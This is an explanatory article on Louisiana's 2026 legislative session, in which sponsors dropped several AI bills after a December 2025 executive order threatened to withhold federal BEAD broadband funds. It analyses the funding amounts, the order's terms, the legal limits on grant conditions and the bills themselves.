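# Louisiana's withdrawal of AI bills after the Trump administration's broadband funding threat, 2026

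## Louisiana's legislature and the federal broadband grant

In late March 2026, six Louisiana legislators dropped seven of the nearly 20 artificial intelligence (AI) bills filed for that year's session. President Donald Trump's administration had threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulate AI, and sponsors from both parties said they would not put Louisiana's share at risk. The threat came in a December 2025 executive order, two months before lawmakers began filing the bills. Five other legislators said on March 30 that they were still pursuing at least six AI bills, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026).

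Trump's party controlled Louisiana's government. Republicans won 28 of the 39 Senate seats and 73 of the 105 House seats in the 2023 elections, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Louisiana legislative session*, and Governor Jeff Landry was also a Republican. Both majorities exceeded the two thirds needed to override a veto (26 senators and 70 representatives), so on paper Republicans could have overridden Landry without Democratic votes. Legislative leaders were also interested in regulating AI. When the session opened, Senate President Cameron Henry and House Speaker Phillip DeVillier issued a release, the Louisiana Legislature's *Legislature Convenes the 2026 Regular Session* (2026), that mentioned AI regulation in its subtitle and gave the protection of children as the main example.

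Louisiana already had some narrow AI laws. Its criminal law covered sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of minors and the malicious spreading of AI-generated nudes, according to Recording Law's *Louisiana AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). In 2024 the legislature passed House Bill 154, which would have banned the use of deepfakes to deceive voters. Landry vetoed it on June 20, 2024, citing "serious First Amendment concerns", and also vetoed a companion bill that would have required watermark disclosures on deepfakes. The next year House Bill 178 became Act 250, which set up a framework for verifying AI-generated evidence in court. It was the first such state statute in the country, according to the legal tracker Ungovr's *Louisiana* (2026). Landry also issued two executive orders in 2025, JML 25-103 and JML 25-109, on how state agencies buy and use AI. The second barred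 Chinese AI platforms, and the Louisiana Governor's Office singled out the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in its recitals. None of these measures regulated how insurers, employers or chatbot companies could use AI, as several of the 2026 bills would have done. Landry vetoed the deepfake bills a year and a half before the December order, so he was wary of at least some AI legislation even when no broadband money was at stake.

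### How a bill moves, and how its sponsor can stop it

The legislature meets every spring. In even-numbered years it holds a general session, which can take up almost any subject except most state taxes. The session lasts at most 60 legislative days (days on which either chamber meets) within 85 calendar days, which in 2026 ran from March 9 to June 1. Members file most of their bills in advance. The prefiling deadline is 5 p.m. on the tenth day before the session, which was February 27 in 2026, and each member may introduce only five more bills after that. The Public Affairs Research Council of Louisiana's *Legislative Trends Among Neighboring States* (2026) reports more than 1,350 prefiled bills. AI bills made up between 1 and 2 percent of them.

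A second cutoff matters more for the events of late March. The Louisiana Legislature's *Sessions*, a constitutional article, bars both chambers from accepting new bills after 6 p.m. on the 23rd calendar day of the session. In 2026 that was March 31, the day after legislators told the Illuminator what they were dropping. A legislator who dropped an AI bill that week had about a day to file a milder one. After that, new language could be added only by amending an existing bill.

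Bills ordinarily move slowly through the Louisiana legislature. In the Senate, clerks read each bill by title on three separate days. The first reading is for information, and on the second the Senate refers the bill to a committee. The committee must hold a public hearing and report back before the third reading, when the full chamber votes on final passage. The bill then goes through the other chamber and then to the governor, who may veto it. According to *State and Local Government in Louisiana*, a House guide from the 2012–2016 term, overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The legislature meets for that purpose after every session unless a majority of either chamber declares the meeting unnecessary.

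A sponsor can stop a bill almost anywhere along this route without anyone casting a vote. The simplest way is to do nothing. House committees generally schedule a bill when its sponsor asks for a hearing, so a sponsor who never asks will probably never get one. Once a bill is on the House floor, only its sponsor or the member handling it can move it forward. Under the House's listed customs, a sponsor can also return a bill to the calendar (the chamber's list of waiting bills) or withdraw it, and the chair will not recognize an objection to either.

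The Senate's version is a little stricter. The Louisiana Senate's *Chapter 10. Order of Business* (2005, with amendments up to 2014) lets an author return a bill to the calendar "subject to call" under Rule 10.17 if no senator objects. The author can then call it up again whenever the Senate reaches that stage of its daily business. If a majority orders the bill back to the calendar instead, reviving it takes another majority vote. Either way, only the author, or a member acting for the author, can move to bring it back.

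Under these rules, someone who wanted to stop an AI bill in 2026 had to persuade only its sponsor, not a committee or a chamber. A bill dropped this way leaves no roll call, so the main evidence of why it died is what the sponsor chooses to tell reporters. The sponsor's decision was also reversible. The press used "shelved", "scrapped" and "withdrawn" loosely for bills whose sponsors had stopped seeking votes, but such a bill could stay formally pending until June 1, which was still two months away on March 30.

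Sponsors who hoped to try again in 2027 faced a more restricted session. In odd-numbered years the legislature meets mainly on taxes and budgets, for at most 45 legislative days within 60 calendar days. The 2027 session is scheduled to run from April 12 to June 10 (Louisiana Legislature, 2026). Each member may introduce only five bills on other subjects, all of them prefiled (local bills that meet an advertising requirement are exempt). With 144 legislators, the limit is 720 such bills, compared with the more than 1,350 bills of all kinds that members prefiled for 2026. A member can bring back an AI bill in 2027, but it will count toward the five and must be prefiled by the deadline.

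### The BEAD program

The money at issue comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal grant program for internet access that Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the program and allocates money to each state. The state then awards grants to internet providers under a plan that NTIA must approve. Louisiana's broadband office, ConnectLA, handles this for the state and calls the construction part of its program GUMBO 2.0.

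States can spend BEAD money in two ways. Deployment funds pay for work such as digging trenches and laying fiber to connect homes and businesses without adequate service. Non-deployment funds are what remains once a state has covered its approved construction projects. The Center Square (2026), a news service, listed cybersecurity training, telehealth, remote learning and coding education as typical uses. Some states had specific plans. West Virginia meant to spend $30 million on a database of its utility poles and $90 million on grants for rural cell towers, according to *New BEAD* on the industry blog POTs and PANs. In Louisiana, ConnectLA (2025) hoped to have enough left over to make some progress on education, workforce training and economic development.

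Before 2025 many states expected to have little or nothing left over. In mid-2025 the Trump administration rewrote the program's rules, under the name "Benefit of the Bargain", and made all 56 states and territories choose their builders again. The new rules gave top priority to the provider that asked for the least money to deliver download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 20. This favored satellite and fixed wireless service (a radio link from a tower to the house) in thinly settled areas, because fiber is expensive to lay over long distances and they need far less construction. Construction budgets fell across the country, leaving about $21 billion, half of the program, not assigned to any construction project.

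No state could spend that money, because the notice that changed the bidding rules also froze it. NTIA withdrew its approval of every non-deployment activity it had already accepted and promised new guidance later. It was also unclear whether the states would ever get the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the $21 billion as savings for taxpayers, and some observers expected the administration to return it to the Treasury. Critics of the rule changes replied that the 2021 law lets each state keep whatever it does not need for construction and use it for related purposes. In December 2025, 164 state legislators wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the full amount, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, was still putting off the guidance on March 6, 2026, three days before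 Louisiana's session opened. Louisiana's lawmakers were therefore weighing their bills against money the state had not received and NTIA had not firmly promised to anyone.

### How much Louisiana stood to lose

News reports during the session put the sum at about $800 million, and The Center Square called this the state's total broadband allocation. That is a mistake. Louisiana's allocation was $1.355 billion, the eighth-largest in the country, by the account of ConnectLA's *BEAD Final Proposal Documents*, and the federal figures agree. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal Louisiana Overview* (2025), with data from October 6, 2025, gives both the allocation and the cost of construction under the revised plan, so the remainder is a subtraction:

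$1,355,554,553 − $498,764,087 = $856,790,466

The $800 million in the news reports is evidently this remainder, rounded down. The remainder is 63 percent of the allocation. NTIA marked its figures as subject to change until the final award, so the exact amount may have changed slightly.

The construction half of the plan covers 127,108 homes, businesses and other locations, about four fifths of them by fiber and 8 percent by satellite. Providers are adding $365 million of their own. Louisiana was the first state to win full federal approval under the new rules, and the Louisiana Governor's Office thanked Trump and Lutnick for it. When the Commerce Department had approved the plans of 15 states and three territories, only Louisiana had access to its funding, Neenan reported in *Trump Commerce Department*.

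NTIA's sheet labels the whole $857 million "cost savings" from the 2025 rule changes. This is misleading for Louisiana, because NTIA had already approved the state's plan under President Biden on January 13, 2025 (*Biden-Harris Administration Approves Louisiana’s “Internet for All” Final Proposal*, 2025). The head of ConnectLA said at the time that construction would take about $750 million and leave about $500 million, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA Approves First BEAD Final Proposal, Louisiana Gets Bragging Rights Again*. (These rounded figures total some $100 million less than the allocation.) The rule changes therefore cut Louisiana's construction bill by roughly $250 million. NTIA got its much larger figure by comparing the new construction cost with the entire allocation instead of the old construction cost, which would have been the natural baseline. The state's broadband office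 had already planned to have more than half of the money Louisiana stood to lose in 2026 left over after construction.

Other Republican states were in a similar position. POTs and PANs lists non-deployment funds of $2.04 billion for Texas, $1.12 billion for North Carolina and $1 billion for Georgia. It also lists slightly more for Missouri, Alabama and Florida than for Louisiana. A threat to these funds thus fell heavily on states governed by Trump's allies.

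The December order's broadband condition applied only to non-deployment funds. It did not cover Louisiana's $499 million for construction, which was to pay for 127,108 connections. But the rest of the state's grant, which the condition did cover, was about $358 million larger.

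## The executive order of December 2025 and its broadband condition

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had twice failed to stop the states from regulating AI. The first attempt was part of the 2025 budget bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, and in June they tied it to broadband money. The Senate Commerce Committee's June 5 text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. The commerce secretary could withhold this money from states "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models", the magazine Reason reported. A grant condition looks more like a budget matter than a ban does, which helped because Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, a process that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but allows only budget matters. The Senate parliamentarian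 accepted the provision after the committee specified that it would not apply to all of BEAD's original $42 billion.

Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Ted Cruz of Texas, the main sponsor, said only states taking a share of the new $500 million would have to comply. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the Commerce Department could use the wording to claw back older BEAD money too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Gross (2025) reported in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* that a late compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children. On the night of June 30 to July 1, the Senate struck the whole provision by 99 votes to 1, and Cruz voted against his own text. The opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according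 to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members. Because senators voted on the ban and the broadband condition together, the result does not show how many objected to the condition.

In November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, led the second attempt at a ban by trying to attach it to the annual defense bill. Trump backed him on social media, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in opposition (ARI, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive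 to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*).

Trump signed the December order nine days later. Reporters had seen a draft in November with the same threat to funding, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed taking broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. The signed version softened some of the draft's language but kept the broadband condition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025).

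### What the order requires

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) states that United States policy is to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Most of the order assigns tasks to federal officials, and a state law is at risk if they decide that it conflicts with this policy.

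Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. One of the arguments it suggested is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expected the task force to argue that companies selling one product nationwide have to design it around the strictest state's rules. The firm also saw obstacles. The Supreme Court has recently doubted that a law is unconstitutional merely because it has economic effects in other states, and private companies usually bring such cases. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont legislators that the argument would probably fail because state AI laws do not seem to discriminate against outsiders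 on purpose. A lawsuit and the loss of broadband money were independent risks.

Section 4 contains the test that matters for the money. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until March 11, to publish an evaluation of "existing State AI laws" that identifies the onerous ones. The order never defines "onerous", but the evaluation must at a minimum identify two kinds of law:

- laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs";
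- laws that may compel AI developers or deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

The order's example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that disadvantage protected groups. Trump complained that the ban may force a model to give false results to avoid unequal ones. Colorado had planned to spend about $406 million of BEAD money on things other than networks, according to the law firm Cooley's note *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule*.

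Louisiana's bills are harder to classify. One of those dropped in March would have limited the use of AI in health insurance decisions, which does not obviously concern truthful outputs or disclosure. Another would have made employers disclose their use of AI in employment decisions. That is closer to the second kind, which includes only unconstitutional disclosure rules, and many disclosure rules are constitutional. Either bill could still have been covered, because the two kinds are only a minimum and the secretary could have added others. But the order's stated aim is to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, which suggests a short list.

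Section 5(a) turned the list into a funding condition. Within the same 90 days, NTIA was to issue a policy notice on who could receive the BEAD money that the 2025 rule changes had saved. The notice had to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also had to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband construction, the growth of AI applications and the goal of universal service, a conclusion Trump had fixed before NTIA examined whether it was true.

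Under section 5(b), agencies must also review their discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets money and on what terms, and decide whether they can require states not to enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. Section 5(a) offers no similar way to keep both the law and the money, though NTIA could have added one to its notice. Section 5(b) has no deadline and names no program, so Louisiana's lawmakers could not have calculated how much money the state might lose under it.

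The order's remaining sections opened other routes to preemption. They directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful outputs. Section 8 asked two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

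### From a state law to a lost grant

A state could lose its non-deployment funds under section 5(a) only after four things had happened:

1. The state had enacted an AI law.
2. The commerce secretary had published an evaluation identifying that law as onerous.
3. NTIA had issued a policy notice making states with such laws ineligible.
4. NTIA had applied the notice to that state and refused it the money.

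The Commerce Department missed the March 11 deadlines, so the second and third steps had not happened when Louisiana's sponsors dropped their bills in late March. Nor had the first step happened for any of the bills. Section 4 covers "existing" laws and section 5(a) covers states "with" onerous laws, so a pending bill could not cost a state its BEAD funding. Section 5(b), by contrast, refers to states "not enacting" an AI law, so the order's drafters could have written a condition about future laws into the BEAD provision but did not.

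Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, told the Louisiana Illuminator there was concern that his health insurance bill was "in violation of" the order and could jeopardize state funding. The bill could not violate the order, which instructs federal officials and does not bind legislators. WilmerHale advised that the order had no immediate and direct effect on states. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, similarly wrote in a post quoted by Government Technology that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

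The second half is more reasonable, because Commerce could identify a bill once it became law. But Section 4 calls for only one evaluation and sets no schedule for updating it. If Commerce had published on time, a Louisiana law signed in June would have come three months too late to be on the list. Commerce could still have published a second evaluation, or NTIA could have written its notice to cover later laws. Lawmakers who gave up their bills were therefore guarding against steps the administration might take, when no rule required anything of them.

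Dropping bills also left Louisiana's existing AI laws in place, such as its deepfake statutes and Act 250 on evidence in court. Commerce could still evaluate these laws, and if it had objected to one, only the legislature could have repealed it. State broadband offices apply for the money but have no power over AI law, as the consultant Doug Dawson pointed out in Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states*.

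### The child-safety exception

The order's exemption for child-safety laws, which many accounts mention, appears only in Section 8(b). That section lists subjects on which the White House advisers must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws: child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, the state's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". The list limits what the advisers may ask Congress to do. Sections 4 and 5 contain no such list, so on the text alone Commerce could identify a child-safety law as onerous and NTIA could withhold money over it.

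It would have been strange for the administration to do this, since section 1 also states that a national framework should protect children. Louisiana's Senate president, Cameron Henry, was evidently reasoning along similar lines when he told the Illuminator, "We're passing child safety bills". He was probably right about the administration's intentions, but the funding condition gave him no guarantee. Some of his colleagues were more cautious, and a bill to limit how chatbots interact with children was among those dropped.

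### What the March framework left to the states

On March 20, 2026, eleven days into Louisiana's session, the administration published the legislative recommendations that section 8 had called for. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to leave the states three areas:

- laws of general applicability, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
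- zoning laws that decide where AI infrastructure goes;
- rules on the state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public education.

It also says states should not regulate AI development, penalize developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, or "unduly burden" people's use of AI for things that would be lawful without it.

On one reading, the phrase "general applicability" makes the framework narrower than the order's exception. A law of general applicability applies to everyone alike, whether or not they use AI. The framework's example is a ban on child sexual abuse material that also covers AI-generated images. Louisiana's bills against such images fit this well. A bill about chatbots and children applies only to AI, so it would fall under "child safety protections" in the December order but perhaps outside the framework. The wording is ambiguous, however,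 because the framework refers to general laws "including particular laws to protect children", and a chatbot law could be one of those. The White House did not object to the aim of such a bill, and asked Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

Luneau's insurance bill was harder to defend under the framework than under the order. Insurers may lawfully decide claims without AI, so limiting their use of AI for that purpose burdens a lawful activity, and the only remaining question is whether the burden is undue. A bill to stop businesses from using surveillance data to charge people different prices for the same product looks more like ordinary consumer protection, since a company could break that rule without AI, for example by using a spreadsheet.

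The framework had no legal force. It contains proposals for Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, and it did not amend the order or define "onerous" for BEAD. But with the evaluation and the policy notice both missing, the framework was the best evidence Louisiana's lawmakers had in late March of which laws the administration would dislike.

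### The dispute over state regulation

The administration argues for a single national rule on the grounds of cost and competition with China. Fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, particularly for start-ups, and because AI products are hard to confine within a state's borders, the strictest state may end up setting the rule for everyone. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Governor Landry, made this argument in Louisiana. Its senior vice president, Erin Bendily, told the Illuminator that AI regulation would slow progress and so affect the country's ability to compete.

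Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a national rule to replace them. Quinlan reported that many state leaders said they acted on deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses because Washington had not. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in a statement reported by Government Technology that federal seat belt requirements began as state laws. Peter Robins-Brown of Louisiana Progress, a left-leaning group that supported five of the 2026 bills, said the demand for rules in Louisiana came from voters, not special interests. Republicans were also divided, and DeSantis and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah both publicly criticized the preemption plan.

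The administration's argument is strongest for laws about how companies build AI models. A developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, and competition with China is most direct in this part of the business. The argument is much weaker for most of the bills that Louisiana dropped, which concerned how insurers, employers and doctors use AI. They already work under rules that vary by state, and it is hard to see how limiting automated insurance denials in Louisiana would help a Chinese AI lab. The administration could answer that many such limits together would shrink the market for American AI. That may be true, but it is an argument against badly designed rules, which Congress can also write.

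### What the 2021 law lets NTIA require

NTIA can attach a condition to BEAD money only if Congress gave it the power. The 2021 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, divides the money among the states by a formula based mainly on how many locations have no adequate service. Each state then submits a final proposal for spending its share. NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" complies with the law's list of permitted uses, is in the public interest, and serves the purposes of the law. If NTIA approves the proposal, it "shall make available" the remainder of the state's allocation. The remainder is everything NTIA has not already released, so it includes money for construction as well as money left over.

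Louisiana could base a strong argument on the word "shall". NTIA approved the state's final proposal in January 2025 and a revised one later that year. On a plain reading, approval obliged NTIA to release the rest of the $1.355 billion. NTIA's best answer is that it withdrew its approval of every non-deployment activity in mid-2025, so it has yet to approve any use for the $857 million.

That answer is plausible, but NTIA would still have to apply the three tests, which are about how the money is used. ConnectLA hoped to pay for workforce training, among other things, and Louisiana's rules on insurers denying claims by algorithm don't affect whether a training course is in the public interest. NTIA might, however, have lawful reasons to refuse that are unrelated to AI. The list of permitted uses includes mapping, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings and affordable devices, and ends with "any use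 determined necessary" by NTIA's head. Workforce training would probably have to qualify under this last item, which leaves the decision largely to the agency.

McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, sets out the fullest case against the condition. He is senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and used to advise the deputy secretary of commerce, so he is not neutral. He expects the administration to argue that AI applications create demand for fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI undermine BEAD's purposes. He objects that this theory has no limit, since NTIA could equally withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency because blockchain applications also need broadband.

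McGrail's second argument is that an ambiguous statute would not be enough to authorize the condition. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over matters of vast economic and political significance. The Court also expects Congress to be explicit when it attaches conditions to federal grants or displaces traditional state powers, and the broadband law never mentions AI. McGrail acknowledges that courts have mostly used the doctrine against regulations and less often in grant cases, so this argument is less certain than his reading of the text.

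Sean Conway, a former general counsel of NTIA, was more optimistic for the government. In Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, he said that the law gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a challenge on this ground could be difficult. The law lets NTIA issue whatever guidance is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the program, but the grounds it lists for taking back awarded money are breaches of the rules on distributing grants, poor performance, and wasteful or fraudulent spending. It also preserves NTIA's "other authority under applicable law", but government lawyers would have to find that authority elsewhere.

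The order's phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" helps both sides. It helps the administration because the order never directs NTIA to do anything illegal, so a state would have trouble challenging the order itself and would have to wait for the policy notice. But the phrase also means that the order adds nothing to NTIA's powers, which helps the states if the 2021 law doesn't allow an AI condition.

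House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) objected more bluntly in a letter to NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, on March 10, the day before the notice was due. They wrote that withholding funds over a state's AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful and a clear impoundment of appropriated funds". Impoundment is the executive branch's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The 2021 law partly supports them, because it requires NTIA to commit all of BEAD's money "in an expedient manner". NTIA could reply that giving Louisiana's share to other states would not be impoundment. But the law allows such transfers only when a state fails to win approval for its plan or fails to use its full share by the deadline, and a state that NTIA forbids to spend its money has not really failed to use it. The Democrats went too far, however, in writing that NTIA cannot limit any use consistent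 with the law's "broad parameters". Congress told NTIA to judge whether each proposed use is in the public interest, so NTIA must sometimes be able to refuse one.

Five days after Trump signed the order, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that NTIA's rule changes of June 2025 could not take effect until the agency submitted them to Congress. Cooley noted that NTIA might also have to submit a notice on AI laws. This could have delayed the condition but probably not stopped it, since submission is easy and, as Cooley concedes, courts cannot enforce the requirement.

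Louisiana would also have struggled to get a court to rule on the 2021 law. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review NTIA's decisions under the program, and it must uphold them unless it finds corruption, fraud, partiality or similar misconduct. WilmerHale suggested that states might challenge the condition as "arbitrary and capricious", the usual complaint under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 2021 law exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from that act. States could argue that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision under the program, though McGrail warns that the Supreme Court has recently taken a narrow view of such claims. Courts are more reluctant to bar constitutional claims.

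### The Supreme Court's limits on grant conditions

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the leading case on grant conditions, the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear in advance, relate to the purpose of the grant, not require anything unconstitutional, and not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion". The states' objections to the BEAD condition fall under notice, relation to purpose and coercion.

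Louisiana's strongest argument is that it lacked clear notice. States must be able to see what they are agreeing to when they take federal money. Louisiana joined a program whose statute never mentioned AI, and NTIA first approved its plan eleven months before the December order. The government can reply that a state would see the policy notice before accepting any non-deployment funds and could turn them down. McGrail answers that the condition has to appear in the statute, or in rules the statute clearly authorizes. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition in *Dole* into law, whereas the president announced this one five months after the Senate had removed a similar condition from a bill. Blair Levin, a telecommunications analyst and former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, thought states had a "material chance" of persuading a judge that this was a job for Congress.

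Whether the condition is related to the grant's purpose is a closer question. The majority in *Dole* did not require a tight connection, and it accepted that the drinking age was related closely enough to highways. Justice O'Connor, who wanted a stricter test, wrote in dissent that Congress may insist on safe highways but may not use highway money to change state rules with an "attenuated or tangential" connection to them, a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*. The AI condition would almost certainly fail her test. Under the majority's test, the government could argue that AI depends on broadband and broadband depends on customers, and Conway thought the order's language about fragmented state rules was included to support this argument.

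The argument still fits Louisiana badly. The order warns of a threat to "BEAD-funded deployments" but withholds only the non-deployment part of the grant. If Louisiana passed an AI law, it would still build its planned connections but would lose training and education programs that might increase their use. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society saw another inconsistency in the administration's invoking AI's need for fast networks just after it had made it easier for slower technologies to win BEAD grants over fiber.

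The government has the better case on coercion. The Supreme Court struck down a grant condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where Congress had threatened to take away states' existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. That threat put more than 10 percent of a state's budget at risk, and the Court called it "a gun to the head" (quoted by the UNC School of Government). McGrail, who wants the states to win, concedes that under the December order even the most exposed states stood to lose only 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending, and only once. Louisiana spends several times $8.6 billion a year, so its $857 million is well below 10 percent of its annual spending.

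A lawyer for Louisiana could argue that the state risked 63 percent of its BEAD allocation, whereas South Dakota risked 5 percent of its money under certain highway programs, according to the summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *South Dakota v. Dole*. The lawyer could add that the formula had already assigned the money to Louisiana, so this was not a new offer. But Louisiana had never received the money or come to depend on it the way states depend on Medicaid to pay for medical care every year, and the Court in *NFIB* cared a great deal about that dependence.

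Even a state with a strong case had reasons not to sue. Levin suggested that the administration might be counting on this, since a state that complied could get its money sooner than one that spent years in court. Conway expected much the same, because states have historically accepted grant conditions they dislike but can tolerate.

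## The AI bills filed for the 2026 session and what the stalled ones would have required

Louisiana's AI bills for the 2026 session ranged from new crimes for sexual deepfakes to detailed rules for companies that offer chatbots. Only a few resembled the laws described in the December order, and some of the stalled bills did not resemble them at all.

### How many bills there were

Louisiana legislators filed about 20 AI bills for the 2026 session, though the exact number depends on when the count was made and what it includes. The Louisiana Illuminator reported nearly 20 at the end of March. *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026), a list from the tracker LegiList, has 19 entries, including Senate Bill (SB) 474, which Senator Gregory Miller introduced on March 31, the deadline for new bills. Adding House Bill (HB) 421, on employment decisions, makes 20. The list omits HB 421, evidently because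 its title refers to "automated decision systems" and not to AI.

The Pelican Institute's *Louisiana AI Legislative Update* counts "more than 20" AI bills, and wider counts reach at least 23, because a bill can regulate AI without naming it in its title. LegiList, for example, omits the bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and a data privacy bill that the Senate passed 36–0 on April 8. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the version the Senate passed had a clause on securing personal data processed by an AI system, but the clause was removed before the bill reached the governor.

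The 20 bills sort roughly as follows:

| Subject | Bills | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and sexual images | HB 119, SB 42, SB 110, SB 346, SB 347 | 3 | 2 |
| Elections and telephone calls | HB 459, HB 639, HB 686 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbots, consumers and personal identity | HB 157, HB 230, HB 295, HB 425, HB 734, HB 791, SB 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Insurance, health care and employment | HB 197, HB 421, HB 880, SB 246 | 2 | 2 |
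| Developers of the most advanced models | SB 474 | 1 | 0 |

Republicans sponsored 12 of the 20 bills, or 60 percent, though they had won about 70 percent of the seats. Democrats were not the main source of the heavier regulation. Four Republicans sponsored HB 734, the "A.I. Bill of Rights", and a Republican wrote the employment bill, which includes a section on collective bargaining.

### Where eleven of the bills stopped

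Most of the stalled bills never got past their first committee referral. The Louisiana Legislature's histories for HB157, HB197, HB230, HB425 and HB791 (2026) all end on March 9, the session's opening day, when the House sent each bill to a committee. LegiScan's *LA HB421* (2026) and BillTrack50's *LA HB295* (2026) list the same last action for two more. Only HB734 has a formal withdrawal on record. The House discharged it from the Commerce Committee on March 30 and withdrew it from the House files the same day, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB734* (2026).

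| Bill | Sponsor | Whom it would have bound | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 157 | Vincent Cox III (R) | Anyone using AI to depict a person for commercial purposes | Referral to House Civil Law and Procedure, March 9 |
| HB 197 | Jessica Domangue (R) | Health care providers | Referral to House Health and Welfare, March 9 |
| HB 230 | Mike Bayham (R) | AI systems that produce images, video or audio | Referral to House Commerce, March 9 |
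| HB 295 | Kyle Green Jr. (D) | Owners and operators of chatbots | Referral to House Commerce, March 9 |
| HB 421 | Vincent Cox III (R) | Employers, including state and local government | Referral to House Labor, March 9 |
| HB 425 | Mandie Landry (D) | Businesses that deal with consumers through automated systems | Referral to House Commerce, March 9 |
| HB 686 | Mike Bayham (R) | People who use AI in telephone calls | Pending in a House committee |
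| HB 734 | Josh Carlson (R) | Chatbot platforms, bot operators, and companies that make or use AI | Withdrawal from House files, March 30 |
| HB 791 | Delisha Boyd (D) | Anyone who offers a chatbot | Referral to House Commerce, March 9 |
| HB 880 | Edmond Jordan (D) | Insurers | Voluntary deferral in House Insurance, April 23 |
| SB 474 | Gregory Miller (R) | AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Return to the Senate calendar, April 21 |

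*SB 474* (2026), from the commercial tracker LegiList, wrongly marks the bill as failed on April 21. The Senate only returned it to the calendar that day. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB474* (2026) lists it as "subject to call", so Miller could still have revived it. It died when the session ended on June 1, along with the other bills still pending.

### Identity and employment

The far smaller of Representative Cox's two bills, *House Bill No. 157* (2026), would have amended a state law that has given people a property right in their name, voice and likeness since August 2022. The bill would have required consent to use AI to create an audiovisual work of a person's identity for a commercial purpose. Commercial purposes include advertising, merchandise and fundraising.

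HB 157 would have left enforcement entirely to private lawsuits. A person whose likeness was misused could have sued under the existing law for the greater of $1,000 or actual damages, plus the profits from the misuse. Defendants could still have filed a special motion asking the court to dismiss a weak case involving free speech early on. Since the 2022 law already covers a person's "likeness", HB 157 would probably have done more to clarify how the law treats AI-made images than to create a new right.

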